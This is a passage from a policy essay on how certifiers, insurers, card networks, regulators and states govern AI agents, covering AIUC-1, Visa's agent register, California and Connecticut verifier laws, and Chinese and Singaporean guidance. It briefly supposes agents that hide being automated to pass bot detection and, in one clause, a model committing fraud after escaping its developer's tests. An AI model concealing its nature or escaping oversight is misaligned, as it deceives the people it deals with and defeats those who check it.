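The user may also have made incompatible agreements. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a consumer who authorises an agent to buy automatically from a merchant whose terms allow only purchases started by a human, while the payment processor classifies the sale differently. If the wrong item arrives, each company can then point to a different contract.

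In a paper presented in AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman expect courts to settle such disputes with doctrines not designed for agents. They predict costly and inconsistent results, and want the companies involved to build a legal framework first. McCormack heads AAA-ICDR, which sells arbitration, so the organisation could profit from such a framework. Still, the Comet dispute supports their prediction. Two courts reached opposite results within five months, and neither decided whether Amazon's terms bind Perplexity.

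One possible compromise is to make access depend on certification. Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements in an economic model. If the platform decides on access, it can wait until users and developers have invested in an agent, then demand payment or shut the agent out. Users and developers expect this, so they invest too little. If the user decides, the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or third parties. Under the third arrangement, which Zhang and Xu call "certified delegation", a platform may refuse uncertified agents but may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated.

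Such a rule would make a certificate valuable by giving the developer a right to enter. Comet's assistant would probably need changes to qualify, since an agent that conceals what it is can hardly be accountable. The scheme would also make the certifier very powerful, and the scheme's value would depend on whether its tests catch dangerous agents. The main obstacle is that Amazon is unlikely to give up its right of refusal voluntarily, so a legislature or court would probably have to impose the scheme.

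### False claims and careless certifiers

Courts and regulators can act against a company that falsely claims a certificate, even if it never joined the scheme. If a vendor puts the AIUC-1 badge on an agent that AIUC never certified, AIUC can sue over misuse of its name, and competitors can sue for false advertising. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act under its power to stop deceptive business practices.

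An exaggeration is harder to punish than an outright lie. A vendor that had only its chat agent certified might advertise that "our company is AIUC-1 certified". The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable customer, so it could object if buyers took the claim to mean that every product had passed. Publishing what the evaluation covered would make such a case much easier to prove.

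Certifiers can deceive people as well. In 2014, the FTC took action against TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe had promised to recheck each certified company every year, but between 2006 and 2013 it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks. It agreed to pay $200,000. AIUC, which certifies AI agents, promises quarterly tests and annual audits. If it skipped them but left the badge in place, the FTC would have a precedent for treating this as deception, even if no agent had caused harm.

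People who relied on a bad certificate may have their own claim against the certifier. European courts disagreed about whether the certifier of the PIP breast implants was liable, and American law is also mixed. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. She had no contract with the publisher, but the court held that it could be liable for endorsing a product carelessly.

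The kettle shop would have a harder case, since a bad refund costs money but injures nobody. American courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and generally do so only for people the certifier meant to inform. AIUC wrote its standard for businesses that buy agents, which should help the shop. But the shop would still have to prove that AIUC was careless, and a mistake in June wouldn't by itself prove that if AIUC had stated only that the agent passed certain tests in March.

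### What an insurer can enforce

Insurance gives vendors that want cover some financial reason to get certified. ElevenLabs was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, and the company says certification made the cover possible.

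The announcement omits the insurer, the limit and the exclusions. A shop that uses one of these agents therefore can't tell whether the policy would pay if the agent read out another customer's address, or whether the money would go to the shop, the customer or ElevenLabs. The limit matters because ElevenLabs' technology powers more than three million agents. If the policy had the $50 million maximum that AIUC advertises, and a single fault affected all of them, the cover would come to about $17 per agent. Such a fault would be very unusual, but the shared software makes it more plausible than three million separate faults.

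An insurer can refuse cover or charge more for it, and it can reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's conditions. It may also try to cancel the whole policy. In 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, asked a federal court to cancel a cyber insurance policy held by the manufacturer International Control Services after a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the manufacturer had claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but had used it only on its firewall. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy, and the manufacturer lost its cover for the attack.

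The same could happen to the refund agent's vendor. Suppose the vendor tells its insurer that staff approve every refund above $100, then removes the approval step to save time. If the agent later pays out $500,000 in false claims, the insurer may refuse to pay. That risk can keep a careful vendor honest between audits, but the insurer will often learn about a broken promise only after the loss.

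### Agents outside every scheme

All these sanctions take away something the operator values, so most of them have little effect on someone with no customers, insurer or reputation to lose. An operator who gains nothing from a certificate need not apply for one. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download an openly available language model, connect it to a browser and run the agent anonymously. No company can then switch the agent off remotely, and the operator doesn't need an API key that could be withdrawn.

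Defenders of private rules reply that an unregistered agent still has to deal with other people. If merchants refuse unidentified agents and banks refuse their payments, it can't make ordinary purchases, whatever model it runs on. Patel (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* that card networks and payment processors could shape the market before courts or regulators do if they decide that some kinds of agent purchase are too risky. This is a good answer for agents that pay with the special tokens card networks issue, because the bank can see that an agent is paying.

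Private rules are harder to enforce against an agent that passes as a person. A signature can prove that a visitor is a registered agent, but people and unregistered agents both lack one, so a shop has to guess which is which from details such as the visitor's browser and behaviour. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 visits a day, of which 2,000 come from unregistered agents. A detector that catches 90% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of people will block 1,800 agents and miss 200. It will also block 980 people, who make up more than a third of the blocked visitors. If one in fifty of those people would have bought a $40 kettle, the shop loses about $780 in sales a day.

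A bank faces a similar problem at the payment stage. If the shopper types an ordinary card number into an agent running on a home computer, the purchase may look just like one the shopper made by hand. The bank's fraud software might flag the purchase as unusual, but the bank can't look up the agent in a register if it doesn't know an agent was involved.

Many merchants also don't want to refuse a sale. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes an experimental Amazon tool that bought goods from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed a flurry of orders from strange email addresses around Christmas. She discovered that Amazon had copied her listings, but didn't worry at first because she was getting customers. Then people began to complain because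 Amazon's listings didn't always match her products. A shop that turns away every unapproved agent may lose such orders to a less careful competitor.

Card networks could give shops a reason to steer customers towards registered agents without banning unregistered ones. In October 2015, the networks made American merchants without chip card readers bear the cost of fraud with counterfeit cards, which banks had usually paid until then. Merchants could keep their old readers, but many replaced them. A network could likewise make shops pay for disputed purchases by unregistered agents and protect shops that accept registered ones. Shops would still need some way to recognise unregistered agents, and the network would need to prove afterwards that an agent had made the purchase.

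Payment rules don't cover an agent that doesn't buy anything. Someone could run an unregistered agent to write fake reviews, send fraudulent emails or file thousands of false refund claims with the kettle shop. The shop would pay those refunds into accounts the fraudster controls, so the bank would see the shop sending money and there would be no purchase by an agent for it to refuse. The shop's best protection is the limit on its own agent, which applies whether a claim comes from a person or from software. Beyond that, the shop depends on the police and ordinary fraud law.

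## How do states license, guide or replace private rules?

Fraud law mostly applies after an agent has done harm. Few governments have the expertise to write detailed technical rules to prevent that harm, and AI may change before such rules take effect. Some states are therefore licensing or registering private assessors, and others publish voluntary guidance. States could go further and take over jobs that private bodies now do, such as keeping the register of agents.

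### Private regulators that compete for customers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that governments struggle to regulate AI because most of the knowledge they need is inside private companies. Governments leave the technical details to industry, which then also decides how much risk the public should bear. Her remedy, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a "regulatory market" that separates decisions about technical details from decisions about acceptable risk.

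The government first sets an outcome. In one of Hadfield's examples, self-driving cars must have fewer accidents than human drivers. The government then licenses several private regulators, which work out how to achieve the outcome, write the technical requirements and check that companies meet them. Every company covered by the scheme must sign up with a regulator but can choose which one and can switch. If a regulator's customers don't achieve the outcome, the government can suspend or revoke its licence.

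A state could apply this to refund agents by requiring that they refuse no more than 1% of valid claims. One private regulator might have staff recheck a sample of refusals, while another might write software that reads the agents' logs. The state wouldn't need to know which method was better, because it could measure the share of valid claims refused.

Hadfield compares her model to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has no competitors, and the commission approves its rules instead of measuring their results. Hadfield wants competition because somebody has to invent better ways of testing AI, and private regulators could raise money from investors to do it.

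One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as banks once shopped around for credit ratings. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please customers, and sees some benefit in this because it keeps the cost of rules down. But she argues that a regulator that fails to achieve the government's outcome loses its licence, and with it every customer. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose false claims. She concludes that private regulators are probably no more likely than public ones to serve the industry's interests, if the government can supervise them well.

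That condition is much easier to meet for some risks than for others. Suppose one regulator's customers wrongly refuse 3% of valid refund claims and another's refuse 1%. A random check of 2,000 valid claims for each regulator should find about 60 errors for the first and 20 for the second. Catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. Suppose the government allows each customer a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, but a lax regulator has ten customers whose chance is 1 in 200 each. There is still a 78% chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes the technical knowledge it lacked in the first place. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for refund agents than for the most dangerous uses of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models).

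### A safe harbour that companies can lose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's idea. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer that chose to join would submit to yearly audits by one of these bodies. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or loss) when other people misused its models.

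If a criminal used a certified developer's model to send the kettle shop thousands of false refund claims, the shop could sue the criminal but not the developer. This protection would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes, or fraud that a model committed by itself after escaping from the developer's own tests. A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards.

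Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would be as unreasonable to hold an AI developer responsible for everything people do with its AI. Without a safe harbour, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first standards through individual lawsuits.

Ball also points out that only about half of the money from American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But Ball's plan has no fund to pay victims, as that programme does. If the police never found the criminal, the kettle shop would bear the whole loss. Ball suggests some softer versions, such as ending the protection when damage exceeds $500 million, but these wouldn't help a small shop.

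To prevent a race to the bottom, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent private body's licence, which would end the safe harbour for all its customers. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, because they could lose their protection if another customer caused a disaster.

Whether this works depends on how likely companies think revocation is. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $2 million a year, and losing the safe harbour would cost it $30 million. With a 5% yearly chance of revocation, the expected cost is $1.5 million, so the lenient body is cheaper. With a 10% chance, the expected cost is $3 million, so a stricter body is cheaper.

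Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it against a body that certified half the industry, because dozens of companies could lose their protection at once. The commission could give careful developers time to switch, as Google did for Symantec's customers, but a long grace period would weaken developers' incentive to avoid lax bodies.

### A public register of agents

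Hadfield also wants a public register of AI agents, modelled on company registers. A company register shows anyone with a claim against a company where to send the legal papers, so they don't have to track down its shareholders. An agent's entry would likewise identify a person or business that is responsible for it.

Private registers such as Visa's could do part of this job, but Hadfield objects that they govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction. If an agent posts a false review of a plumber who has never dealt with Visa, Visa has no obvious duty to tell her who runs the agent.

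Under Hadfield's scheme, the law could require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. The state could then revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law, which would quickly end most of its economic value. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". Card networks already have a similar power, but the state's would rest on legislation and, presumably, come with a right of appeal.

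Like private registers, the off-switch doesn't work against an agent that passes as a person. It is also unclear what the state should register. Registering every short-lived helper that an agent starts would be impractical, and registering each operator would usually be enough for serving legal papers. However, Hadfield thinks the law may one day let agents own property and be sued directly, and each of those agents would then need its own entry.

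### How California's safe harbour disappeared

California came close to adopting a version of Ball's plan. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the state's IVO bill. Successive drafts of the bill, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers less and less legal protection.

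The law that California enacted in September 2026 gives developers less protection from lawsuits than its earlier drafts would have. For example, a certified customer service agent might tell a customer that it is safe to keep using a kettle with a cracked base, and the customer might get an electric shock and sue the developer. In an early draft, the certificate was an affirmative defence, so it could have defeated the lawsuit. In a later draft, it created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the customer would have had to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

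That is a small reward, since a court might well have considered a good audit anyway. As worded, the benefit also depends on which standard the auditor followed, not on who the auditor was, so a developer might get it without hiring an IVO. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to use one.

The state's role shrank too. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft in which a new commission would have written both minimum and advanced safety standards. The enacted law gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, which will mainly draw on standards written by others. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish procedures for suspending IVOs and criteria for designating them, which must cover their expertise, methods and independence. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

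The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter but regulates auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign staff who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep records for ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct to the state. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's own standards.

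An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company the week after it ends.

AB 1405 covers audits that check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An AIUC-1 audit checks compliance with a private standard, so AB 1405 probably doesn't apply unless the audit also covers California's legal requirements. If the law did apply, AIUC could no longer help a small vendor install safeguards and then audit them itself. The kettle shop might not notice the difference, however, because the auditor has to give its report only to the company it audited.

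Registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. Auditors describe their own methods and qualifications, and the state must say prominently that it doesn't endorse them.

### Connecticut's pilot

The legal basis for Connecticut's IVO pilot is section 47 of HB 5222, which became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). HB 5222 repealed and replaced a similar provision, section 33 of SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which Governor Ned Lamont had signed (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). Both laws appear in accounts of the pilot because the legislature passed it twice.

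The section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs but gets no dedicated budget for the work.

Under the pilot's enacted text, each applicant proposes which harms it will assess, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the application. Kalkar and colleagues instead describe the pilot as using risk standards set by the state. The enacted text reverses Hadfield's arrangement, in which elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable. A careful department could reject weak proposals, but an applicant that chooses its own target has an obvious reason to choose an easy one.

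Connecticut is closer to Hadfield on enforcement. The department can revoke an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. An IVO must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in where or how a company uses it.

A verified company can use its verification as evidence in court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the IVO assessed that type of harm. In the cracked kettle case, the developer could show the jury a verification that covered dangerous advice, but couldn't use it against the state's attorney general. A company that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction loses this benefit.

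The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after the section takes effect. It first has to approve the IVOs, which then have to find customers, so the evaluation may cover less than a year of results. That should be enough to show whether companies want to take part, but probably not whether verification prevents injuries.

### Frontier audits and the threat of pre-emption

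Illinois is the only one of these states that requires audits of AI developers. A law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers but doesn't specify who should approve them. Virginia has only asked its Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence and let each IVO choose the risks it assesses.

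Two federal proposals would go further than Illinois. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026, provides for audits twice a year and would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, license the IVOs. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. Neither had become law by October, when Kalkar and colleagues compiled their list.

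The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This might encourage more firms to become IVOs, since one bad assessment of a frontier model could otherwise bankrupt them. But it would also protect careless assessors, and would block claims like those that women with PIP implants brought against TÜV Rheinland.

The same draft would override, or pre-empt, some state AI laws. The final wording would determine which ones. Illinois's audits seem the most likely to be overridden because they cover the same developers and risks as the federal draft. California's register and Connecticut's pilot might survive a clause about frontier models but not one about AI in general.

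Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would also override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic said the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and would change. Ball, too, would prefer a single federal system, because companies would otherwise face different liability rules in different states. But a weak federal law could end state experiments before anyone knew which worked.

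### Which laws reach an agent at work?

The refund agent's vendor isn't a frontier developer, so neither the Illinois law nor the federal proposals would require anyone to assess its agent. Under Anthropic's draft, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act only if there were an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The kettle shop's agent is limited to $1,000 a day, so its losses would fall far short of that threshold.

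California's laws can cover agents because they apply to AI systems as well as models, and they define AI broadly enough to include software that acts on its surroundings. SB 813 also requires the state to consider how well an IVO can assess a system "in operation". Connecticut's text refers to "artificial intelligence models", so it is less clear whether it covers the tools and instructions around a model. But a change of use can trigger a reassessment, so the pilot can probably cover at least some agents. In both states, assessment would be voluntary for vendors.

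Kalkar and colleagues object to the focus on frontier models. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need evidence about AI in their own work, and most harms they might cause fall far below the thresholds for catastrophic harm.

Ball defends starting with the most advanced models. Only a few companies build them, so a government can realistically watch those companies, and dangerous new abilities are likely to appear in these models first. Every agent built on a safer model could also benefit. These are good reasons for Illinois to audit frontier developers, but such audits won't help the kettle shop judge its refund agent. For ordinary agents, American states have so far created ways to approve or register assessors and left their use to the market.

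### China sorts agents by risk

China's Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026 address agents directly and distinguish them by risk. In sensitive sectors, they provide for filing (giving the authorities information about an agent), testing, and the recall of agents that turn out to be faulty. For low-risk uses, they rely on self-assessment by companies, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The kettle shop's refund agent would probably count as low-risk, and texts such as the Internet Society of China's standard for customer service agents could supply some of the detailed rules for it.

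The Opinions also provide for registration platforms and voluntary credit evaluation. In Chinese policy, "credit" covers trustworthiness in general, not just whether someone repays loans. A developer with a poor rating could lose customers even without being fined. The registration platforms resemble Hadfield's proposal, and Hadfield notes that China already has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots.

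Secondary accounts disagree about whether the Opinions are binding. In China, an "opinion" is a policy document that guides officials, and it ranks below laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. Under Article 16 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, documents of this rank can't create administrative penalties. The authorities can therefore fine a company that departs from the Opinions only if it has also broken a law or rule.

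The Opinions may have more force in practice than this suggests. Ministries can turn them into binding rules, and existing laws on cybersecurity, personal data and product safety already apply to many agents. A company that needs an official's approval for something else also has good reason to follow official policy. A developer in a sensitive sector would be unwise to treat filing and testing as optional. For low-risk agents, the Opinions officially encourage private rule-makers but leave the content of the rules largely to them.

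### Guidance without a licence

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the media regulator IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises companies to limit an agent's powers before using it, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life and help users act responsibly. The kettle shop could follow the first two recommendations by setting its $100 refund limit and naming the manager who answers for the agent.

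The framework is voluntary and offers no certificate or safe harbour, so a company that follows it can still lose a lawsuit. Guidance of this kind is quick to publish and easy to revise, which helps when agents change every few months. But careless companies are the least likely to read it. Singapore partly makes up for this with its assurance sandbox, where companies can get help with testing.

In the United States, CAISI started the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. It aims to get companies to agree on technical formats before incompatible systems become established. NIST can't force anyone to adopt the results, and it doesn't certify agents.

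But voluntary guidance can gain legal force when laws refer to it. Applicants to Connecticut's pilot must explain how their methods fit with relevant guidance from bodies such as NIST. California's registered auditors must list the standards they apply, and AB 1405 mentions NIST's among them. If Congress passed the June draft, CAISI, which now offers advice about agents, would also license the firms that evaluate frontier models.

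The table compares these arrangements by who decides and what a company gains from a good result.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who checks | Is it compulsory? | What a certificate or good result earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | Government | Competing licensed regulators | Yes | Good standing with the government |
| Opt-in private governance (proposal) | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, every year | No | Protection from tort claims over misuse by others |
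| California SB 813 | A state agency, mainly using existing standards | Designated IVOs | No | Evidence in a lawsuit, but not a defence |
| California AB 1405 | Other state laws | Registered auditors | Auditors must register; the law requires no audits | Nothing further |
| Connecticut's pilot | IVOs propose and the state approves | Up to five IVOs | No | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Illinois's audits | The legislature | Independent auditors | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | Compliance with the audit duty |
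| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Federal government | Licensed IVOs | Yes, for the largest frontier developers | Compliance with the assessment duty |
| China, sensitive sectors | Government | Authorities, through filing and testing | Where a binding law or rule requires it | Depends on the sector's rules |
| China, low-risk uses | Government in outline; platforms and industry in detail | Mainly the companies themselves | No | Possibly a better credit evaluation |
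| Singapore's framework | Government | The company itself | No | No certificate |
| NIST's initiative | Industry, with NIST's support | Nobody | No | No certificate |

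## By what right do private bodies govern agents?

The managers of Visa's agent register make decisions that may determine which agents get past many shops' bot defences. Developers, shops and shoppers cannot vote these managers out, whereas voters in Connecticut can replace the legislators who created the state's pilot for private verifiers. Visa has the power to keep such a register, but that does not settle whether developers ought to accept its decisions, including ones that seem wrong.

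### Power and the right to rule

Legitimacy is a justified claim to be obeyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes authority as a right to issue commands and possibly enforce them. A body can have power without that right, like a gang that collects protection money from shops.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish an institution's right to rule from a widespread belief that it has that right, and from self-interest and fear as reasons to obey. Suppose Visa told developers to renew their agents' keys every month. One developer might comply because monthly renewal limits the damage from theft, and another because Visa would otherwise remove her agent. Neither has to think Visa has any authority. A developer recognises Visa's authority if she sees a reason to follow the rule even though she thinks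 yearly renewal would be just as safe and nobody would catch her. Buchanan and Keohane call this a "content-independent" reason. Their example is a club member who has reason to follow the club's rules because she agreed to them, whether or not each rule is a good one.

They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which states created by treaty, so their argument applies to Visa only by analogy. The argument is still useful because it doesn't require a legitimate body to be perfectly just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they supported only institutions they considered fully just, they would support hardly any. A legitimate body can therefore have some bad rules, and its critics should try to reform it before they reject it.

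This question hardly arises when people need a common rule and few care which one it is, as with the side of the road to drive on or the text format of an agent's signature. It does arise for admission to a register, because any criteria let in some developers and shut out others.

People may also accept a rule-maker for reasons that prove little about its right to rule. Black explains in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) that some people accept a regulator because it serves their interests, others because they approve of its goals or procedures, and others because they can't imagine an alternative. A small shop might accept Visa's register only because it has no other way to recognise agents.

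Black adds that regulators can gain legitimacy by linking themselves to bodies that people already trust. Visa told VentureBeat that it works with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the OpenID Foundation. This work should help different systems work together, but the IETF's open procedures don't make Visa's admission decisions any more open.

### A say, a fair procedure and good results

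Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, sorts the grounds for legitimacy into input, throughput and output. Input means the people affected take part or have representatives. Throughput means the process is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. Output means the policies work. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf had contrasted input with output, and Schmidt added throughput to cover what happens between them.

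Black's survey of arguments about regulators similarly lists democratic claims, constitutional claims about proper procedure, and claims about performance. It also includes claims about justice, which concern whether a regulator pursues the right ends. A register that worked perfectly but existed to keep out a rival's agents would fail on justice.

Good results can hide a bad procedure. Suppose 1,000 developers apply to a register and 50 of them are fraudsters. A register that rejects all 50, along with 400 honest applicants, can report that none of its agents has committed fraud. That would satisfy shops, but the report would leave out the 400 wrongful rejections. An appeals process would help those applicants and also reveal errors in the register's criteria. Schmidt argues that the three grounds can strengthen one another in this way, though improving one can also harm another. For example,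 if every new defence against fraud needed a vote of all cardholders, fraudsters would have changed their methods before the vote was finished.

### The case for private rule-makers

Private bodies often know more than the governments that might replace them. Visa handled 289 billion transactions in its 2024 financial year, according to VentureBeat, and few public agencies can study fraud on that scale. Private rules can also cover purchases that cross borders. If a Canadian shopper's agent runs on American servers and buys a kettle from a German shop, one card network can apply the same rule throughout, while the three governments might need years to agree on one.

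Speed is another argument for private rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a further framework for automated buying on 18 April 2026, six months after its agent protocol. The European Union had longer than that to set up AI sandboxes and missed its original deadline.

Defenders can add that participation is voluntary. A vendor that dislikes AIUC's certificate can sell its agent without one or support a rival standard, whereas a citizen can't opt out of a tax. If enough vendors leave, AIUC loses its income. On this view, vendors' ability to leave holds AIUC accountable at all times, as elections periodically do for a government.

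Private rules may also be better than the realistic alternative. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?*, describe how private schemes multiplied where governments had failed to address global social and environmental problems. They consider the strongest of these to be schemes that track responsibly made goods along the supply chain. A critic of AIUC should compare it with what shops would otherwise rely on, which today is often the vendor's own assurances.

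Democratic governments would not necessarily represent everyone an agent affects either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that such governments answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard foreigners. A law passed in California might suit Californian developers and shoppers without anyone having consulted the German shop. Buchanan and Keohane also reject the idea that global bodies must be as democratic as states, because no worldwide public or electoral system exists that could control such bodies.

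Finally, private authority lasts only as long as states tolerate it. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), describes how accounting associations from ten countries set up what became the International Accounting Standards Board. By 2010, more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. Critics objected that nobody on the board represented non-commercial interests, and governments then created a public monitoring board. Governments could oversee an agent register in the same way, but they can also use this power badly. Daugirdas describes how the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the company's limits on how others could use its AI.

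### Who is outside the room

Expertise can justify letting private bodies settle technical questions about agents, but not every question they decide. A cryptographer can say how long a signature should remain valid. But a detector that blocks unregistered agents will also block some people by mistake, and how many is acceptable depends on how much weight those people deserve, which technical knowledge cannot settle. Companies that sell or run agents dominate the groups that make such choices, while shops lose sales and shoppers have to spend time proving they are human.

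Visa can reasonably reply that it needs both shops and cardholders and would lose money if it treated either badly. This incentive protects the average shop, but it does much less for a small group whose complaints cost Visa nothing, such as people whose screen readers look like bots.

The right to leave also gives a private body little legitimacy when leaving would do serious harm to those it governs. Buchanan and Keohane say that a small democratic state hardly joins the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would harm it so much, and that consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose customers all pay by card. FBT Gibbons gives examples of how fast a platform can change the terms on which others built their businesses. Twitter changed outside developers' access in 2023, Reddit changed its prices for access the same year,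 and Meta restricted AI providers in its WhatsApp business terms in 2025. AIUC's vendors can still do business without a certificate, so the argument from exit works quite well for AIUC, at least while its certificate remains optional, but poorly for Visa.

It doesn't work at all for people who never joined. Black reports a common complaint that non-state regulators exclude the people their decisions affect, who then have no political or legal way to hold the regulators accountable. Dividing the work among several bodies makes this worse. If Visa keeps the register, Cloudflare filters the traffic and the shop chooses the settings, each may blame another when a developer asks why their agent can't reach the shop.

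### Four bodies and their rules

Under Visa's developer guide, a company must complete Visa's onboarding, register its agent with the Visa Agent Registry Service and move through three environments, called Sandbox, Certification and Production, with Visa's approval before each move. Connecting to the Sandbox takes about ten business days. A smaller developer can instead work through an approved intermediary, which must supply the developer's legal name, website and either a business identifier, such as a tax number, or details of its relationship with a bank that processes card payments. A hobbyist with no registered business might have neither.

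The guide lists no admission fee, vote or appeal. In October 2025 Visa wouldn't tell VentureBeat how many agents it had approved or how long vetting took, and it gave no details of its criteria or of any fee. Visa publishes its core rules for the banks in its network, except for the parts it considers proprietary, competitively sensitive or risky for security. Its older register of service providers gives some idea of how removal could work. If a provider's validation documents expire, Visa highlights its entry in yellow for 60 days and then in red for 30 before removing it. This procedure is predictable, but Visa also reserves the right to remove any provider at its discretion.

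The IETF, which published the signature format that Visa uses, is almost the opposite. It has no membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists and comment on drafts for free. Its working groups don't vote. Instead, a chair judges whether there is "rough consensus", which requires the group to address serious objections but not to satisfy everyone. Participants who disagree with the chair's decision can appeal through several levels. In practice, large companies can pay engineers to follow these discussions for years, which a small shop can't afford. The FIDO Alliance, which is writing rules for agent logins and payments, is less open and charges its members annual dues.

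| | Visa's register | AIUC-1 | IETF | Connecticut's verifiers (from October 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Companies that Visa approves | Vendors that apply; outside contributors advise | Anyone | Up to five approved organisations |
| Who decides | Visa | AIUC | Working groups, by rough consensus | A state department approves the verifiers, which assess companies |
| Cost | Not disclosed | Five to six figures a year | Free by mailing list; meetings charge a fee | Not yet known |
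| What anyone can read | Technical guides, but not the full admission criteria | The standard, but no pass marks | Drafts, discussions and final standards | The statute; the verifiers' methods don't exist yet |
| Appeal against a decision | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Several internal levels | Probably the courts, for a rejected verifier; unclear for others |

Judged by participation and procedure, the IETF has by far the strongest claim to govern agents. It also has the least need to justify itself, because it can't keep any agent out of a shop. Visa can, and it discloses much less about how it decides. Visa's best argument for its authority is its results, but a developer can't check whether its register is accurate without knowing how many honest agents it rejects.

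AIUC is more open than Visa because a vendor can read its requirements before paying. Its claim to good results would be stronger if it published failure rates. Connecticut's verifiers will have the backing of an elected legislature, which neither company has. But the public's influence has to pass from voters to legislators, then to a department and then to a private verifier. Buchanan and Keohane warn that popular control can become nominal over such a chain. Connecticut's pilot also has no results yet.

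### A developer who can't get in

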